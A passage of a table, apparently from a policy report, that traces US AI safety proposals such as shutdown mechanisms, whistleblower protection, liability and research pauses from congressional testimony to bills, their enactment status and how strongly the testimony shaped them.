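| Published safety plans | Toner, September 2024 | Obernolte-Trahan Frontier Act, 2026 | Not enacted; similar laws in California and New York | Weak; labs and California provided examples |
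| Shutdown mechanism | Russell, July 2023 | Lieu-Moran kill switch bill | Not enacted | Weak to moderate |
| Whistleblower protection | Saunders, Toner and Mitchell, September 2024 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, 2025 | Not enacted | Moderate; Grassley was already interested |
| Liability | Russell, July 2023; Ohm, September 2026 | 2023 framework; AI LEAD Act, 2025; Hawley's bill on AI agents | None enacted; Hawley announced the last in September 2026 | Weak; mainly the sponsors' own plans |
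| Slowing AI research | Kokotajlo, September 2026 | Sanders-Casar pause; proposed bans on recursive self-improvement | Not enacted | None for the pause; possible for the bans |
| Duty of care | No direct request; Russell's proof of safety was similar | Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft, 2026 | Not enacted; talks stalled in September 2026 | Weak; Thune was already working on the bill |
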